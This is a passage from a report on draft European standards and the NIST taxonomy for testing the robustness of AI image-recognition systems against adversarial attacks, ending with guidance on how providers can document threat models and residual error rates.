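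The draft standard most relevant to attacks is prEN 18282, which covers cybersecurity. The May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on preventing and detecting adversarial attacks, choosing which attacks to test, stating what the attacker knows, and setting acceptance criteria. According to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard will provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. Public comments on the draft closed in July 2026, and the text may still change.

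Other parts of the standards work are further behind. A Luxembourg government list from July 2026 shows that a standard for evaluating the accuracy of computer-vision systems is still in development (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*). None of the major European drafts has robustness in its title. The first standard approved for the AI Act, in June 2026, covers quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*).

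NIST, the US standards agency, published a taxonomy of attacks and defences in 2025 that Talluri calls authoritative. It gives testers and customers shared names for attacks, but it sets no minimum level of robustness. Road vehicles and medical devices have their own approval rules, and manufacturers have to check whether those rules cover deliberate attacks on image recognition.

Until the standards are final, a provider can choose a threat model from the list of likely attackers, record every attack it ran, and explain why it considers the remaining error rate acceptable. A customer can ask for this record before buying and put its own estimates of q and c into the break-even formula.
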